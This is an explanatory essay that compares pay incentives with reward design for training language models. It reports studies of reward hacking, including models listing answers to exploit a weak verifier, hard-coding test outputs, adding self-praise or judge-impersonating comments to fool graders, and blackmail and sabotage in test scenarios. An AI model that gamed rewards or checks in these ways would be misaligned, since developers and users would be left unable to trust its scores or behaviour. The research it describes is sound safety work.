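A developer also gains nothing by breaking a promise. An employer who withholds a bonus keeps the money, but a developer who changes a reward from 1 to 0 saves no money and, if the answer was correct, harms only her own model. The constraint that drives the results of Baker and colleagues is therefore absent, so their limits of 12.5, 5 and 1.2 per cent have no counterpart in training, and neither does their finding that a better formula can make discretion unworkable. A better verifier might lead a company to hire fewer reviewers, but it would do so to save money on review.

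Bonus pools lose their purpose for the same reason. Group-relative training slightly resembles a pool, because lowering one answer's reward raises the advantages of the others. But the same model produces all the answers, so there are no rival workers to resent how the reward is divided.

Protecting people from bad luck is also not a reason to override scores in AI training. If a server fails and a correct function scores 0, the model suffers no hardship that the developer would have to compensate. Discarding the score still makes sense, because training on it would teach the model the wrong lesson. Only one of the two problems that Höppe and Moers distinguish, the mismatch between formula and aim, applies to AI training.

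### The conclusions that survive

In the economic model, if no one is tempted to cheat and the judge is perfect, the employer pays on judgement alone and needs no formula. AI developers keep their formulas because judging every output would cost too much and reviewers make mistakes.

Baker and colleagues consider imperfect judgement in an extension where the supervisor's assessment has its own distortion, independent of the formula's. They find that the employer should rely less on judgement and more on the formula as the supervisor's assessment gets worse. In their set-up without the promise problem, the best weights are inversely proportional to the two variances. Suppose the formula and the supervisor's assessment both have a variance of 0.25. Either alone yields 0.20. Using both, with a bonus of 0.44 on each, yields 0.222, because they are often misleading on different days. If the assessment's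 variance is only 0.05, it should get five times the weight of the formula, and the formula adds almost nothing to the 0.238 that the assessment yields alone.

The gain depends on the supervisor's errors being independent of the formula's. A supervisor who shares all of the formula's distortions adds nothing, and the value stays at 0.20. A reviewer who glances at the test results before approving code is close to that case. The exact figures assume a worker whose disutility of effort is a², so only the general direction of the result applies to AI training.

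The advice to use weak incentives when a measure is poor also has to be adapted for AI training. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield take it from Baker and colleagues and from earlier work by Holmström and Milgrom. In Holmström and Milgrom's example, a teacher whose pay depends on her pupils' test scores will spend less time teaching creative problem-solving, which nobody measures, so a fixed salary may be better. The equivalent for a self-driving car would be to reward speed less than one could, so that the much less reliable reward for considerate driving still has some influence.

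However, shrinking a reward does not by itself weaken the incentive in training. Group-relative training divides by the spread of the scores, so halving every score has no effect. A developer who distrusts the tests can instead lower their weight relative to something else, such as a rubric for readable code, or strengthen the penalty for moving away from the starting model. That penalty is the closest equivalent in training to a worker's dislike of effort.

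Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also suggest rewarding a system for broader results. If a photo-tagging system also earned reward for the size of the social network and for avoiding bad publicity, the reward would discourage offensive tags that its designers never thought to penalise. But experience with pay is discouraging. Michael Gibbs, one of the researchers in the dealership study, compares bonuses based on a large company's total profit to a lottery ticket, because one employee hardly affects the total. A single tag among billions would affect the company's revenue even less, and the effect would be hard to detect in training.

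The evidence on how people judge carries over in part to training, which cancels some of the errors that matter in pay. If a reviewer gives every answer in a group an extra half point, subtracting the group's average removes it. If she scores four answers 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.7, dividing by the spread as well gives the same advantages as scores of 0, 0, 0 and 1. Compressed ratings therefore do not weaken the signal as they do in pay, but small, arbitrary differences count as much as large, considered ones. Training does not cancel generosity towards one kind of answer, or criteria that change from month to month, as they did at the bank. Generosity can make employees feel fairly treated and work harder, but it does not have this effect on a model.

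Research on pay applies directly to the reviewers, who are employees with limited time. Bol's finding that supervisors judge less carefully when information is harder to gather applies to them too. Paying reviewers for each answer they checked would give them a reason to check quickly, and paying them for each hack they reported would risk the problem that Sears had with its mechanics. OpenAI's proposal to hold managers accountable in their performance reviews for the safety of a training run would also base pay partly on judgement, and it will work only if those managers trust whoever reviews them.

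## Rules, rubrics and human judgement compared in model training

An employer can reward work by formula or by discretion, and a developer training a language model has a similar choice. At one end of the range, a program compares each of the model's answers with a stored one. At the other, people judge the model's work throughout training. Rubrics and learned reward models fall in between. Once trained, a reward model scores the same answer the same way every time, as a program does, but nobody wrote its criteria or can look them up.

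| Design | What it measures | Typical error | Cost | How to revise it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact-answer check | Whether the final answer matches a stored one | Accepts a right answer with bad reasoning behind it; rejects one in an unexpected format | Almost nothing per answer, but someone must supply the key | Edit the program |
| Rubric applied by a language model | Whether a reply meets written criteria | Credits a criterion the reply only half meets; misses faults the rubric leaves out | At least one model call per reply | Rewrite a criterion or change the grader |
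| Learned reward model | How likely people are to prefer a reply | Overrates replies unlike those it learned from | Thousands of comparisons first, then little per reply | Collect new comparisons and retrain |
| Continuing human judgement | What a person thinks of the current model's output | Haste, shifting standards, trust in a persuasive presentation | Seconds to hours of someone's time per output | Give reviewers new instructions |

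### Why DeepSeek used rules for reasoning

The Chinese company DeepSeek used fixed rules to reward reasoning tasks. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the training of a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero on mathematics, coding and logic with two rewards of equal weight. One checked the final answer or ran the code against tests, and the other checked that the model had put its reasoning between the required tags. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent.

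DeepSeek decided against using learned outcome or process reward models for these tasks. As Lambert explains, an outcome reward model predicts whether the whole answer is right, while a process reward model scores each step of the reasoning. DeepSeek's developers had observed that such models are prone to reward hacking in large-scale training. Retraining them would also have taken a lot of computing power and complicated the process. Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero would have kept producing text unlike anything a reward model had learned from, and each correction to the reward model would have meant training it again.

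The rules used to train R1-Zero did not measure readability, and the model's reasoning was hard to follow and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the next model, DeepSeek-R1, the developers added a reward for the share of words in the intended language. They kept it even though it slightly lowered the model's test results, because people preferred readable reasoning.

Requests for writing or general advice have no answer key, so DeepSeek used reward models for these. It trained one for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of replies. An earlier language model, DeepSeek-V3, judged which reply in each pair was better. The developers balanced the lengths of the preferred and rejected replies so that the reward model would not learn to favour long ones. They used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because they had found that longer training on them could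 lead to reward hacking.

### Stopping human feedback early

Developers can keep correcting a learned reward during training instead of limiting how long a model trains on it. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, tested whether this makes a difference. Their agents learned to control simulated robots and play Atari games. A person watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better clip in each pair. A reward model learned from these choices while the agent trained on its predictions, and the person continued to judge new clips of the agent.

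In one experiment the researchers gathered all the comparisons at the beginning instead of throughout training, and the agents did poorly. In the table-tennis game Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies. The early clips showed only unskilled play, so the reward model learned only part of what makes play good, and the agents then reached situations that no clip had covered.

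A program supplied the comparisons in this experiment, using the game's real score. The result is therefore good evidence for collecting feedback throughout training, but not about the quality of human judgement. Christiano and colleagues tested that separately. In most of the Atari games, human comparisons worked about as well as the program's or slightly worse. In a racing game they worked better, because people gave credit for any progress towards overtaking. In Qbert, the agent trained on human comparisons never passed the first level, possibly because the short clips were hard to judge.

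Contractors usually took three to five seconds per comparison. The researchers estimated that 5,000 comparisons would cost only about $36 at the American minimum wage, against $25 for the computing. At the same speed, comparing Xiaomi's 25,000 outputs in pairs would take 10 to 17 hours per training step, and long coding sessions can't be judged that quickly.

Developers such as DeepSeek have since kept repeated feedback but used language models for much of the judging. Wolf and colleagues found that repeating the feedback still helps when a model supplies it.

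### An exact rule with a gap in it

A model can exploit what a checking program fails to check, even though the program cannot be flattered. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, models had to find a rule explaining why some toy trains travel east, such as that they carry a red car, but they listed the eastbound trains instead. The ordinary verifier accepted these lists. A stricter one renamed all the trains before checking, which made a list of the old names fail but did not affect a rule about red cars.

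The researchers trained two copies of Olmo-3-7B, an open model, for about 500 steps each, one with the ordinary verifier and one with the stricter verifier, and kept everything else the same. For the copy trained with the ordinary verifier, scores under both verifiers rose together until about step 250. The ordinary verifier's score then kept rising while the stricter verifier's score levelled off, leaving a gap of about 3.5 points out of 10. No gap appeared for the copy trained with the stricter verifier.

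Some released models take the same shortcut. On 1,000 of these tasks, GPT-5 used it 4 times and the much smaller GPT-5-nano used it 368 times. GPT-5-mini never used it at its lowest reasoning effort, but used it 32 times at medium effort and more than 80 times at the highest. Models that the researchers believed were not trained on verifiable rewards never used it. The researchers had to guess how OpenAI trained its models, so these counts are weaker evidence than the experiment. Training on verifiable rewards also doesn't always produce the shortcut. The larger Olmo 3 model never used it, although its successor, which was trained longer in the same way, used it 13 times.

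This rule was easy to revise. Once someone recognised the trick, a mechanical change to the verifier removed the reward for it, and nobody had to judge individual answers.

### Rubrics and the models that apply them

A grader can misread a criterion in a rubric, or the rubric can lack a criterion it needs. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied both problems in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer medical and scientific questions with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger and more expensive GPT-OSS-120B as the grader, keeping all other training settings the same.

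Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria for which the model had just started to receive credit and used three leading language models to check whether its replies deserved it. The table shows the share of this new credit, weighted by each criterion's importance, that all three rejected.

| Grader used in training | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
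| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Before training, GPT-4o-mini had agreed with the three checkers on about 83 per cent of medical criteria and GPT-OSS-120B on about 92 per cent. Training turned this modest difference into a large one by repeatedly rewarding replies that the weaker grader had wrongly credited. Both graders erred by giving full credit when a reply met half of a two-part criterion, crediting content that the reply did not contain, or accepting a related point in place of the required one. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the model trained with the weaker grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The other model was still improving when training ended.

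A better grader can't make up for a criterion missing from the rubric. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* reports that, in the same study, a grader using the rubric preferred the trained model's replies on 85.8 per cent of prompts, but judges without the rubric preferred the original model's on 78.4 per cent. About 90 per cent of the rubric's weight rewarded replies for including something, so the model learned to include more, and its replies became more complete but less concise and less accurate. A standard sentence advising the reader to see a doctor, for example, could earn credit for safety. The judges without the rubric may also have been wrong, but language models used as judges more often err by favouring long replies, so their preference for the shorter ones is more convincing.

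Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted faults in a grader so they could tell when a model began to exploit them. One language model scored replies against a rubric, and a second added half a point if the reply had an irrelevant feature: certain words, a certain layout, a blessing, or self-praise. They trained Qwen3-4B with each feature on two tasks, following instructions and answering health questions, and it learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight runs.

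Although the bonus was always the same size, the model began exploiting it at step 68 for blessings in health answers and only at step 478 for self-praise in the instruction task. Early in training, blessings were about as common in good health answers as in poor ones. Self-praise appeared mostly in poor answers, so the rest of the reward initially discouraged it. This suggests that developers should worry most about irrelevant features that already accompany good work, since ordinary training will make those more common even without the bonus.

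Self-praise did the most damage. On a separate test of following instructions, the original model scored 31.7, a model trained without the planted fault scored 33.3, and one that learned to praise itself scored 23.7. On health questions, the corresponding scores were 42.8, 47.4 and 36.1.

Reading replies one at a time was a poor way to detect the hacking, as it was with OpenAI's goblins. Two monitors that examined each training step on its own missed it in three of the six runs. An AI agent that compared early replies with late ones detected it in all six, on average within 20 steps of the researchers' estimate of when it began. However, Wang and colleagues planted only one fault per run, and a real grader probably has several.

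### Giving the judge an opponent

An AI judge may do better if a critic points out the flaws in what it is judging. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They used reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) to train a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, voted on each solution eight times, and the share of votes in favour, r, was the reward. In the debate version, the model in training also played a critic, which argued against the solution and earned 1 − r. The researchers also trained a model with an exact-answer check, so the study directly compares a rule with two forms of judgement.

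| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Exact-answer check | 77.3% |
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge after a debate | 74.7% |

Debate recovered about 45 per cent of the accuracy lost by replacing the exact check with a judge. This comparison of peak accuracies understates debate's advantage, because accuracy under the judge alone fell after its peak, and a developer without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training. With debate, accuracy stayed close to its peak. Under the judge alone, the model learned to add comments that impersonated the judge or a critic, and these appeared in about 90 per cent of solutions by the time training was 30 per cent complete. The judge's assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

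The critic could also exploit the judge. When the researchers did not limit the length of its critiques, it wrote more and more and won almost every time. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain subtle errors. In some runs the prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but it did so less and less because it earned reward only when the judge rejected a solution. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations. Letting the solver reply made the weakened judge more reliable.

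Other variations did not help. The model hacked the reward sooner when the judge saw two solutions side by side than when the judge saw one. Untrained critics did no better than no critic. Kenton and colleagues describe a similar study by Wells and colleagues, in which accuracy rose but the critic increasingly fooled the judge. The benefit may therefore depend on details such as the word limit and the difficulty of the problems. Debate also needs more training steps, because only half of each batch trains the solver and the researchers had to lower the learning rate to keep training stable.

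### Letting the right answer overrule the judge

Usually a person overrides a rule. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, did the reverse and let a rule override a judge. Their model had to count the pairs of whole numbers x and y between −100 and 100 that satisfy

12x² − xy − 6y² = 0

The left side factors into (3x + 2y)(4x − 3y). The first factor is zero for 67 pairs and the second for 51, which makes 118. But x = y = 0 appears in both lists, so the answer is 117.

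A language model judged each solution and gave credit for up to five steps, worth 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.25. Fixed rules then gave an answer of 117 a score of 1.0 and an answer of 118 a score of 0.6, regardless of the judge's credit. Any other answer kept the judge's credit. A solution that repeated the same reasoning without reaching 117 lost 0.3, and one that did not mark its final answer as required lost 0.5. No score could fall below zero. The table applies these rules to invented solutions.

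| Solution | Judge's credit | Rule | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches 117 by a route the judge mostly fails to recognise | 0.10 | Right answer | 1.00 |
| Takes four correct steps and answers 118 | 0.35 | Near miss | 0.60 |
| Takes four correct steps but counts one factor only and answers 67 | 0.35 | None | 0.35 |
| Does the same but keeps repeating itself | 0.35 | Repetition, −0.3 | 0.05 |
| Takes all five steps but marks no final answer | 0.60 | Format, −0.5 | 0.10 |

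An exact-answer check would score the last four solutions 0, so the model would learn nothing from them if they formed a group in group-relative training. The mixed reward gives them an average of 0.275, so the update favours the answer 118 most. This deliberately reinforces a wrong answer that needs only one correction. The judge's credit is at most 0.6 in total, so a wrong answer can never score as much as the right one, however sound its reasoning looks.

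Before training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved the problem in 3.9 per cent of 128 attempts. Training with an exact check raised this to 10.2 per cent, and training with the mixed reward raised it to 92.2 per cent. The researchers also started from a version they had trained to avoid the right answer, 117. It never gave that answer under either reward, but its average mixed reward rose to about 0.6, the maximum for a wrong answer.

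Clay and colleagues trained and tested the model on this one problem, so some of the improvement could come from memorising the number 117. But they found that the model combined steps into valid solutions of its own, which suggests it learned more than the number. Writing five milestones and a likely near miss for each of thousands of problems would take a lot of work.

Whether the rule should override the judge depends on how much of the task the rule checks. This problem requires only a final answer, 117, so a judge who disagrees with the exact check about that answer is wrong. But if a judge notices that the middle-position function is wrong even though it passes its tests, a rule that always gives passing code 1.0 would undo the judge's correction.

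*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) gives rules priority within a rubric. A program checks whatever criteria it can, and a language model judges the rest, given only the material needed for each one. The method handles serious faults, such as repetition or writing in the wrong language, separately.

### Checkable and open-ended tasks

Kenton and colleagues compared the three rewards directly in mathematics, using the same starting model and problems for each, and the exact check gave the highest accuracy. This supports DeepSeek's choice, although the judge in this comparison was a general language model, not the kind of trained reward model that DeepSeek had rejected. The exact check's drawback was a larger gap between the model's reward on training problems and on new ones, and the researchers do not know why. The train puzzle shows that a rule can lose its advantage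 if it checks too little, and the AIME experiment shows that a judge's partial credit can help when the model almost never finds the right answer.

None of these studies includes an equivalent comparison for open-ended tasks. Mahmoud and colleagues compared two graders that used the same rubrics, but they did not train a model on the same questions with a learned reward model or with human reviewers. Their reference was a panel of language models, which agreed with human experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other. The results are a good reason to pay for a stronger grader, but not to prefer rubrics to another design.

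There is even less evidence about continuing human judgement. Christiano and colleagues compared early with continuing feedback, but the feedback came from a program instead of people. The tests of Preference-Based Reward Repair also used a program. Neither study involved language models. Research on pay suggests that human judges would know things the formula misses but would also apply shifting standards. It can't show which would matter more in training.

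Debate might not work as well on open-ended tasks either. A judge of mathematics can rework the problem if the solver and critic disagree. As Kenton and colleagues point out, a judge of advice or of a policy argument has no such check and may find it harder to tell a sound argument from a merely persuasive one. Researchers could compare the designs fairly on medical questions by training one copy of a model with each design on the same budget and having doctors compare the models' answers without knowing which design produced them.

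## Giving reasons for an override

A reviewer who changes the middle-position function's score from 1 to 0 may add a note that the function fails on lists of even length. The training update uses only the 0. Her reason can still help colleagues who face a similar case later, and outsiders who want to know how a company trains its models. It can also help the model, but only if a developer turns it into training text.

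### Why a changed score is ambiguous

The zero makes the middle-position function less likely. But the same parameters produce everything else the model writes, so the update also changes other behaviour, and the score does not determine how. The model might become more careful about unusual inputs, start to avoid short functions, or learn to surround careless code with reassuring comments. Any of these changes would make the function rarer, but they would have different effects if a user next asked for the most common item in a list, where a careful programmer has to decide what to do about ties.

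Rewarding good behaviour is ambiguous in the same way. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the character Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, gives the example of a model trained always to recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional, even when this doesn't serve the person. The model might infer that it is the kind of entity that cares more about protecting itself from blame than about the person, and act that way in other situations.

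That example is hypothetical, but *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) reports something similar. A model fine-tuned on answers that expressed obscure tastes, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos, sometimes gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. Training on popular tastes did not have this effect, but earlier work had found it in models trained to write insecure code. Tan and colleagues suspect that the model perceived ill intent in the examples, although nothing in them was harmful.

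### Inoculation prompting

If nobody catches a hack, it still earns a reward, so training reinforces both the hack and whatever the model infers from it. To address the inference, a developer can use inoculation prompting, which means leaving the bad answer in the training data but changing the prompt to request exactly that answer. After training, the model receives ordinary prompts again.

Another paper called *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Qwen-2-7B, a small open model, using Python problems that each had one visible test. Every training solution was a cheat that hard-coded the answer to that test. For example, if the problem was to find a median and the test used the list 3, 1, 2, the function would just return 2. The researchers added an instruction to each training prompt, such as to write code that works only on the given test and fails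 on other inputs.

When later prompts left out the added instruction, the model produced more correct solutions and fewer hacks than one trained on the same data with unmodified prompts. With two of the four wordings of the instruction, it did better than before training, although every training example was a cheat. The researchers think it still learned Python syntax and the habit of following instructions. Leaving the training prompts unchanged and asking for a general solution only afterwards worked less well, as did adding irrelevant instructions during training, such as not to write in C#.

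Tan and colleagues explain the effect by arguing that an instruction to cheat makes the cheating answer less surprising to the model, so training has less to change. To see how this could work, suppose as a simplification that the model either hacks, with probability p = σ(z), or solves the problem properly. Training on an example of hacking raises z at a rate equal to the gradient of log p with respect to z, which is 1 − p. If the model would hack 10 per cent of the time under an ordinary prompt, the rate is 0.9. If the added instruction raises that to 80 per cent, the rate falls to 0.2, and training pushes the model much less towards hacking unprompted.

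The meaning of the instruction seems to matter more than its wording. In one experiment, Tan and colleagues first taught a model that a persona called Alice writes in capitals and one called Bob writes in Spanish. A prompt that relied on this association could inoculate the model only after that lesson. In another experiment, they trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers in capitalised Spanish, with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" in the prompt. The model later answered in English, often in capitals, so it had learned to capitalise but not to use Spanish.

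Surprise does not fully explain why inoculation works. If it did, the prompts that best provoke a behaviour before training should also inoculate best against it. Wichers and colleagues found correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 between these two effects in four cases. In the fifth, the Qwen model described above, none of the prompts provoked hacking before training, yet they still reduced it afterwards. The researchers note that this model had not been trained to follow instructions. It may have learned to follow them during fine-tuning, in which case the instruction would have made hacking less surprising only in the later examples.

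### What the instruction does and does not remove

An inoculation can stop a model from concluding that it is malicious but leave the behaviour it was trained on in place. Tan and colleagues added the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to three sets of training data: insecure code, reward hacks and obscure tastes. Malicious answers to unrelated questions became much rarer with all three, but the models still showed the narrow behaviour they had been trained on, even when the sentence was absent. A developer who wants a model to stop hacking, and not just to stop concluding from its hacks that it is malicious, needs an instruction that describes the hack.

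Wichers and colleagues found a similar limit when they trained a model to praise users and agree with them. Instructions to praise the user reduced later praise, but most did not reduce agreement with wrong answers. Instructions asserting that the user was right did reduce that agreement. The effect of wording would also be hard to predict, since telling the model to "behave as if" the user's solution was correct worked much better than telling it to "respond as if" it was.

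Some models will not act on the instruction. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that prompts asking for bad medical advice or general misconduct often failed to elicit that behavior, perhaps because the models refused harmful requests. Asking the models to play a wicked advisor worked better.

Users can also still get the behaviour by asking for it. Tan and colleagues could bring out broad misalignment in inoculated models with various prompts, including "You write insecure code", which did not appear in training and does not ask for malice. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) reduces this leakage by leaving the instruction off a small set of clean examples, so that training also includes the desired behaviour under ordinary prompts. An explicit request still brings back the undesired behaviour, though the paper describes a variant that ties it mainly to a password.

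Both studies of inoculation prompting used supervised fine-tuning. For reinforcement learning, Wichers and colleagues propose sampling answers under the ordinary prompt x and then updating the model as though the prompt had been x′, which includes the instruction:

Δθ ∝ Ψ · ∇θ log πθ(y | x′)

An override changes Ψ, the number attached to the answer. This method keeps the reward and changes the prompt instead, so it could be useful when a developer knows the tests are weak but cannot tell which answers exploit them.

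She would then have to add the instruction to honest answers too. Wichers and colleagues tried this with clean training data and found no significant loss of performance on the tasks, though in one of two settings the model became worse at following instructions in general.

### Teaching the model why

Inoculation prompting tells a model that someone wanted the bad answer, but doesn't explain why a good answer is good. Anthropic tries to give such reasons in its constitution, which Askell and colleagues wrote mainly for Claude to read. An earlier version was a list of standalone principles. Anthropic's post *Claude’s new constitution*, which introduced the current text, argues that to use good judgement in new situations, models need to understand why the company wants them to behave in certain ways.

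Askell and colleagues give two reasons for explaining constraints to Claude. They consider Claude capable enough to use its own judgement once it understands the relevant considerations, much as employers trust experienced professionals without a rigid checklist. They also think that judgement combined with a few well-understood rules generalises better than unexplained constraints. They still see advantages in clear rules, which are predictable, make violations easy to identify and are harder to argue a model out of. The constitution therefore includes a few absolute prohibitions, which it also explains.

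Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) provide evidence about the second ground in *Teaching Claude Why*. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 in invented scenarios where it could reach a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. They then fine-tuned it on different kinds of examples.

| Extra training | Amount of text | Misconduct in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
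| Similar scenarios in which the assistant behaves well | about 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same kind of scenarios, with replies that discuss the ethics | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| More of those replies | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

In both the second and third rows, the assistant never took the unethical option. To get more ethical discussion in the replies, the researchers added instructions when they generated the examples, such as to be open about uncertainty and to leave final decisions to people. They removed these instructions before training. The discussion appeared in the reply itself, not in a hidden chain of thought.

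The advice in the last row is less like the tests, because a user faces the dilemma and the model only comments on it. Claude wrote these examples by drafting a reply and then revising it using the relevant part of the constitution. Without the revision, misconduct rose to 19 per cent, nearly as high as with no extra training.

The reasons probably made the difference, but the comparison does not isolate their effect. The added instructions also encouraged deference and honesty, and the revision could have improved the advice as well as the explanation. A cleaner test would keep each reply's decision and tone but replace its reasons with irrelevant ones of the same length.

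A result in the appendix fits the idea that surprising examples teach more. The researchers also tried placing an instruction to be ruthless before well-behaved replies during training, and they report that this lowered misconduct further. This reverses inoculation prompting, in which a prompt that makes a hack more likely weakens what the model learns from the hack. Here the prompt makes good behaviour less likely, so the model learns more from an example of it.

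Developers can also give a model explanations before training it on rewards. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AI systems that explain why the characters act as they do. With a large set of this material, the rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 per cent. In a related experiment with a smaller model, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. However, that training rewarded harmless behaviour, so the result does not show that the benefit would last if training rewarded hacking.

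### A reason or a scoring key

The main objection to explaining an override is that the model may learn only what the grader rewards. This concern is serious because, in the study of reward-seeking described earlier, a model became more or less honest depending on what it had read about its grader.

A defender of explanations can reply that a reason differs from a scoring key. "The tests now include the list 1, 2, 3, 4 and expect 2.5" is a scoring key, which a model can satisfy by adding a special case for that list. "People will use this function on lists of any length and expect the average of the two middle values" is a reason. It also covers a six-item list that no test includes, and it would still apply if the developer removed the tests.

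However, a model that seeks reward can work out part of the key from the reason. If the developer says she cares about lists of any length, the model can infer that she has probably added a test for even-length lists. Whether an explanation works as a reason or as a key therefore depends partly on what the model already aims for, however carefully the developer words it.

Kutasov and colleagues report results that support both the objection and the reply. Training on scenarios much like the tests reduced misconduct in the tests but not on a separate, broader automated audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such scenarios, almost never used blackmail in them, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training.

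The advice examples support the reply. Although they looked little like the tests, they reduced misconduct on them and gave the best overall result on an older version of the broad audit. They also did better than the responses that discussed ethics in scenarios resembling the tests. Apparently, a model applies reasons more widely only if they appear in varied situations, not just in near-copies of a test.

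Inoculation prompting is also relevant because its instructions nearly spell out how the output will be scored. The Qwen model's prompts repeatedly stated that its code only had to pass the visible test, yet the model still hacked less under ordinary prompts. So describing a faulty test to a model does not necessarily make the model exploit it. The effect seems to depend on whether the model treats the hack as a particular user's request or as the general way to succeed. However, none of those prompts mentioned a hidden grader that disagreed with the user, which is the situation that worries people who study reward-seeking.

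A model may also know its developer's reasons without adopting them. After training on the constitution, Kutasov and colleagues' models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked "what do you think". The gap persisted even in Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers also write that they do not believe their methods would reduce the risk of a model learning to hack in environments that encourage hacking. Explaining an override therefore does not remove the need to fix known faults in the tests.

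The evidence on actual overrides is indirect. The misconduct that Kutasov and colleagues studied did not come from a faulty reward, and the inoculation experiments left the bad examples in place. A developer could test this by correcting the median reward for three copies of a model, giving the first no explanation, the second the new test cases, and the third the reason for them. The developer could then compare the copies on tasks with different gaps and check whether each still behaved well when it seemed that nobody would check. Until someone does this, it seems sensible to explain the purpose of a correction but keep the exact tests, thresholds and audit methods out of the model's training text.

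### Records for the developer's own staff

Colleagues need more detail than the model does, including details that would amount to a scoring key if the model saw them. A useful entry in an override log would identify the output, the model version that wrote it, the old and new scores, the input on which the function failed, and the requirement it broke. It would also include the reviewer's name and what would change her mind.

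Such a log helps reviewers decide similar cases in the same way and makes their disagreements easier to resolve. Suppose two reviewers each check the same 200 functions and disagree about 24 of them. Their scores alone would not show why. If their reasons show that 18 of the disagreements are about which median to return for a list of even length, adding one sentence to the instructions could raise their agreement from 88 to 97 per cent. If the reasons instead show that one reviewer ran the code and the other only read it, a clearer definition of the median would not help.

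Reasons also make it possible to reverse some overrides and keep the rest. Suppose a team has overridden 400 scores on statistics tasks and then learns that its users want the upper median. If 90 entries cite the requirement to average the two middle values, the team can find them and restore the original scores or remove those entries from the data used to retrain a reward model. Without reasons, someone would have to read all 400 outputs again. The team can also use the recorded model version to find the checkpoint from before the mistake and, if it wants, go back to it.

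Research on pay illustrates the problem more than it tests written reasons as a remedy. At the retail bank where supervisors kept changing their criteria, written reasons would have let a branch manager compare one quarter's criteria with the next, though they might also have given her better grounds for complaint. A record of why Anthropic's reviewers dismissed correct warnings about training environments would show whether they kept making the same mistake, which a count of dismissals can't show.

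Someone who expects a colleague to check her reasons also has more incentive to run the function before judging it. But if she knows what that colleague likes to read, she may write to please him. Having a different person each week check a random sample of entries would make this harder.

### What British companies report about pay

Company boards have had to explain their overrides to outsiders for years. The current UK governance code, the Financial Reporting Council's *UK Corporate Governance Code 2024*, covers companies in the main UK listing categories, wherever they are incorporated, and has applied to financial years since January 2025.

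Under Provision 37, pay schemes for directors should "enable the use of discretion to override formulaic outcomes". They should also let the company withhold an unpaid award (malus) or recover a paid one (clawback). Under Provision 41, the annual report should explain how far the company applied discretion to pay outcomes and why. Under Provision 38, a company that used malus or clawback in the past year should clearly explain the reason. The FRC also bars directors from deciding their own pay, which is set by a committee of non-executive directors who are independent of management.

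A company may depart from a provision if it explains its choice in its annual report, which is public. The FRC expects the explanation to give the background, the rationale, any risks and how the company will reduce them, and when it intends to comply. The FRC checks the reporting of a random sample of 100 companies but lets investors judge whether an explanation is good enough. Investors who find one weak can press the directors to change course.

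A developer who announces that she has withdrawn a reward could also use the list of what an explanation should contain. Accounts of faulty rewards, including OpenAI's, tend to explain the background and rationale well. They would be more useful if they also gave a date by which someone will check whether the correction worked.

Having to justify a decision can also influence which decisions people make. According to Alvarez & Marsal (2024), a consultancy, about 95 per cent of the discretionary changes that companies made to formula-based pay in the 2024 season of annual meetings were reductions. The firm attributes the imbalance to investors' suspicion of increases. The formulas may also have overpaid more often than they underpaid, and the figure does not distinguish between these explanations. Even so, if a developer requires a long justification for raising a score and none for lowering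 one, reviewers will probably leave many correct answers at zero.

### What European regulators can ask to see

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to keep technical documentation. Annex XI lists the information regulators may need, and Annex XII lists what providers must give companies that build products on their models. The European Commission's *Transparency Chapter of the Code of Practice* (2025) includes a standard form to help providers document this information. Signing the Code is voluntary. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published*, following the Code is not conclusive evidence that a company has complied with the Act.

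The item on the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* that comes closest to covering an override is a general description of the model's key design specifications, including the rationale and assumptions behind them. A decision to start or stop training on users' thumbs-up ratings could reasonably count as a key design choice, but changing one function's score from 1 to 0 would not. A general description would also be unlikely to mention individual repairs to the tests, such as those that Avalon-M1's developers made during training.

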